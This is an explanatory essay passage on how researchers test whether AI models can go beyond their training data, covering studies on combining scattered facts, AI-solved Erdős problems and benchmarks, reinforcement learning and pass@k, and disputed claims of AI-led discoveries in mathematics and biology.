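Still, the result is a good example of a model learning something that experts do but don't mention. The tutors routinely encouraged children, but the guide based on their interviews listed encouragement as only one of many options. GPT-4o found the habit in their replies and turned it into an instruction that beginners could follow. This worked because tutoring by text message leaves a complete record of what the tutor did. To do the same for the baker, someone would have to record the pressure of her hands and how each loaf turned out.

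## Testing whether a system can go beyond its training data

GPT-4o picked out the tutors' habit of encouraging children because it was given their replies. A model might also go beyond what people have written down by combining hints scattered across its training data, deriving consequences from information it already has, trying things and learning from the results, or taking in new information while it works. In each case, a good test has to rule out the possibility that the answer was already written down somewhere the researchers didn't look.

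### Joining scattered hints

No single document gave the floor on which the committee met in 1974, but it could be inferred from a memoir, two letters, a brochure and an invoice together. In *Connecting the Dots*, Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can learn to combine hints like these through training. They gave a real city a made-up name, such as "City 50337", and further trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements of its distance from cities the models already knew. None of the statements identified the city, but afterwards the models could often identify it as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it.

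One distance isn't enough to locate a city, since a city about 2,250 kilometres from Istanbul could be anywhere on a large circle. If it is also about 5,840 kilometres from New York, at most two points remain, and a third distance normally picks out one of them. The link between "City 50337" and Paris was therefore new, but it came from combining the distances with what the models had learned in pretraining about where cities are. The researchers had invented the name, so a hidden source for the link is easy to rule out.

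Later work suggests caution about calling this reasoning. Atticus Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that in many such experiments the extra training had mostly added a constant push towards some general concept. Training still had to find a concept that fitted the data, but this is very different from combining separate pieces of evidence to reach a conclusion.

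Models can also fail to combine two simple facts. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans trained models on invented facts in separate documents, such as who a person's spouse is and where that spouse was born. When asked where the person's spouse was born, the models did no better than chance unless they first wrote out who the spouse was. Claude's success with the capital of the state containing Dallas doesn't contradict this, because those facts are famous and appear together in many documents.

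A model would therefore be much more likely to find the committee's floor if it had all five documents in its context and room to write out its reasoning than if each document had appeared once in its training data. With ordinary pretraining, it is also very hard to show that a model inferred a fact, because outsiders can't search the data for a document that simply states it.

### Proofs nobody had found

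A mathematical proof needs no new information about the world, so the limit on what training data can convey doesn't stop a model from finding one. But the proof may already be in a paper that few people have read.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found solutions in papers unknown to Thomas Bloom, the mathematician whose website lists the problems. Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but the solutions had already been published.

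Bloom later helped build a better test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, starts from the mathematician Terence Tao's complaints that companies making such announcements publicise successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the cost, the amount of human guidance, or how much of a solution was already in the literature. Bloom therefore chose 68 problems in advance from the 652 that were open in August 2026. He judged that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

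Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. They had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

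Astra solved three more in less systematic attempts with larger budgets. One of these problems, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections add up to the same total. Both 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 6, 7 have this property, but the second set has a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. People had found sets that brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be made as small as one likes.

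Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the five solutions took over $220,000 of computing across all attempts. Most of the remaining problems had two to five failed attempts each.

An overlooked paper is less likely to be the source of Astra's solutions than it was for AI solutions in 2025, because mathematicians have worked on most of these problems for decades. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model it has tested is June 2026, before anyone is known to have solved any of the problems. However, OpenAI's training summary for Astra mentions some data from as late as 6 August, so the gap between the training data and the first known solutions is smaller than the cutoff suggests. Astra also disproved one conjecture six times, and on a first look the disproofs used three distinct arguments. This is slight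 further evidence against recall, because a model reciting a single stored proof would be less likely to vary its argument.

Even if a system did not retrieve a stored proof, its ideas may not be new. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts can need a long time to tell whether this has happened. Some machine-made solutions seem to go further. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier one that drew on a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

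Another way to exclude published answers is to use problems that someone has solved privately. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the First Proof project, in which mathematicians contributed problems from their own research whose short proofs they had never published or posted online. Unlike open problems, these are known to have solutions. In the project's second round, expert referees passed at least one AI solution for 7 of the 10 problems.

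### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of mathematical results, produced largely by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that it claimed complete solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and solutions to special cases for another 27%. Knowing how many problems were tried partly addresses Tao's complaint about unreported failures, since it implies that about 9% led to publishable results. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so it is hard to tell how much guidance the model had.

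The first corrections came within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, some of which had faulty proofs or citations. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Software can confirm that such a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians care about. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that a Lean proof doesn't establish that a result is new either.

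By 29 October, Epoch AI counted 17 of the 68 problems on Bloom's list as solved, many of them by OpenAI's manuscripts. That count is more informative than OpenAI's own total because Bloom picked the problems before anyone knew which ones would be solved. But it isn't comparable with Astra's two out of 68, since OpenAI's model wasn't working under Epoch's rules.

Many of the manuscripts have not yet been understood by anyone. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it out. Chuma and colleagues quote Grant Sanderson, who makes films about mathematics, as saying that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem". Such a proof may establish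 a fact before it improves anyone's understanding.

An apparently new result can also come from unpublished work. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had also been working on it, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. A search of the published literature would have prevented the embarrassment of 2025, but it can't settle an allegation about unpublished work.

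### Learning by trial

In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person by playing against itself. It was given the rules but no human games, and it learned which moves work from the results of its own games. Language models can be trained in a similar way, through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives the models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

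The dispute is largely about success within k attempts, which researchers call pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate on one problem from 20% to 90% and lowers its success rate on another from 1% to zero.

| | Before | After |
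|---|---|---|
| First problem, one attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Second problem, one attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average, one attempt | 10.5% | 45% |
| Average, within 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

The trained model does far better when each model gets one attempt per problem. But with 256 attempts, the untrained model almost always solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so it can solve a wider range of problems.

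In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had many. The researchers concluded that the training methods of the time mostly made models more likely to produce solutions the base model could already reach.

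Lucky guesses can inflate success over many attempts. Yue's team used problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues checked some of the written reasoning by hand and found valid solutions among the base models' rare successes. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) had another language model judge the reasoning as well as the answer. By that measure, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models on AIME problems however many attempts they had. This is some evidence that guessing accounts for part of the original result, though the strength of that evidence depends on how well the judging model spots bad reasoning.

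*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, argues the opposite. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. On some tasks, it succeeded where the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were smallest where the starting model was already strong, which included much of the mathematics. This makes the two studies easier to reconcile, because Yue's team tested models mainly on subjects that pretraining covers heavily.

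Training on successes can teach a model to solve problems it almost never solves at first, if the training mixes easier and harder tasks. The model may learn the parts of a solution separately and then put them together. Training only on the hard problem would rarely produce a success to reinforce. If a model solves that problem once in 10,000 attempts and gets 64 tries, the chance of at least one success is only about 0.6%.

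In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to combine operations it already knows. They first taught it a set of operations on strings of letters, giving the operations meaningless names so that pretraining couldn't have covered them. Reinforcement learning on pairs of operations then taught the model a general way of combining them, which also worked on longer chains than it had practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems didn't work nearly as well.

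Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) controlled the pretraining data too, in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. Reinforcement learning improved the model's chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice tasks were just beyond what the model could already do. This seems to best explain the earlier disagreement. Reinforcement learning can add abilities when it builds on ones a model already has, but it only makes existing abilities more reliable when the tasks are badly chosen.

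These controlled results come from small models, and outsiders can rarely repeat the experiments on the strongest models because developers don't usually release the versions from before reinforcement learning. The distinction also matters less in practice than in theory, because at $300 an attempt, an ability that works once in 10,000 attempts would cost about $3 million to use.

### New information while a model works

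Private documents and databases can give a model information that isn't public, but a model with access to a source may not use it well. Anthropic describes a study in which research agents had to collect genetic sequences from a database of viruses. Even the strongest models weren't consistently accurate enough, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100% when they could use a conventional program to fetch the records.

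Instruments can supply facts that nobody knew before. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Claude designed new proteins for 15 targets, with little human involvement after the first prompt. More than 20% of the designs by two of the models worked in the laboratory, but the rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. Claude's knowledge of proteins evidently helped, but the experiments showed which designs worked. Many of the targets were well studied, so earlier designs might have been in the training data. The researchers also included two new targets, where copying is a less likely explanation for any success.

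### Who found the enzymes

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reports that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a tool for editing genes. The new system involves a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria.

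About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours examining more than 200,000 known reverse transcriptases from public databases. They selected 3,500 candidates, then narrowed these to 20. One agent noticed a long series of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA beside one of the enzymes and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) explains that the enzyme was already known, but the significance of the repeats and of an accompanying protein was apparently new. Laboratory tests then showed that cells copy the repeats into a series of short RNAs, though nobody yet knows what the system does.

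Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They hadn't published their findings but had shared them with Claude while using it for their work, including drafts of Mestre's dissertation and a paper. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that "Claude was also not trained on any user transcripts" and reports its statement that its biologists had no access to them. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's training summary for Claude Opus 5, which lists users' chats among the training data, unless the statement referred only to the model that ran the search.

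Mestre doesn't claim to know that Anthropic used his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says he finds it more plausible that the search involved more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic's scientists had given the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, and one biologist considers four of the six authors senior experts in the field. The announcement didn't include the exact prompts. Mestre is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers the enzymes, and a bioengineer in California said many people in the field knew about these systems.

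It is also possible that Claude found the pattern independently. Mestre was struck that Claude and his group had used data from the same 2022 experiment to show that the RNAs exist. But an experiment that recorded the RNA of these viruses is an obvious place to look, so two independent searches could easily lead to it. A shared mistake or arbitrary choice would be much stronger evidence of copying, which is why mapmakers used to add streets that didn't exist.

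Anthropic could help settle the matter by searching its training data for passages from Mestre's drafts and publishing the agents' prompts and full records. Finding no such passages would be strong evidence against copying through training, but it wouldn't show how much the scientists had steered the agents. If both accounts are honest, the agents found the repeats themselves, but scientists in Copenhagen already knew about them.

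A cleaner test would use a finding that biologists have neither published nor typed into a chatbot. Researchers could give AI agents the biologists' raw data and see whether they reach the same finding. *Kosmos* (2025), a study of an AI system for scientific research, comes fairly close to this design. Three of the system's findings matched ones in preprinted or unpublished manuscripts that it didn't open during its runs. The unpublished manuscripts make the better test, because a preprint might have been in the training data of the system's language models.

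### Which gaps each route can close

Suppose a bakery's oven runs hot on the left, and nobody has written this down. A model could infer it if the staff's messages often mentioned dark loaves from that side, but not if nobody had ever mentioned the loaves. A model could also derive some things that nobody had written down, such as how much flour forty loaves need, given the recipe, or the proof of a conjecture that has been open since 1931. It couldn't derive the oven's fault this way, because the faults of a particular oven don't follow from general principles.

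A system that controlled the oven and photographed the loaves could learn to turn the trays by trial and error, even if nobody had told it about the fault. But each attempt would take as long as baking a loaf, while a proof checker can judge large numbers of attempted proofs in a day. The system also needs a way to recognise success. Browning is easy to measure, but a program can't easily judge whether someone has taken a customer's joke the right way.

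New input closes the widest range of gaps. It includes private documents, such as the owner's recipe, and measurements, such as a thermometer reading that would reveal the fault in the oven within an hour. But even if sensors recorded the feel of the dough, a system would still have to handle dough. Yuval Elani, who works on biochemical technologies at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots aren't close to doing the fiddly, one-off laboratory tasks that a good student does almost instinctively. Georgescu and Narayanamurti argue in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* that tacit knowledge is essential for discovery. The protein designs are a partial counterexample, though people or existing machines still had to make and test them.

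An agent that read the staff's messages every day might also pick up much of their collective tacit knowledge, such as which customer is joking, but only if it stayed involved and people corrected it.

None of the tests in this section measures whether a system can find a question worth asking. Bloom chose the 68 problems, and Erdős had posed most of them. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. The enzyme search goes slightly further, since the agents had to decide which of 3,500 candidates looked interesting, but Anthropic's scientists had already chosen to look at reverse transcriptases.
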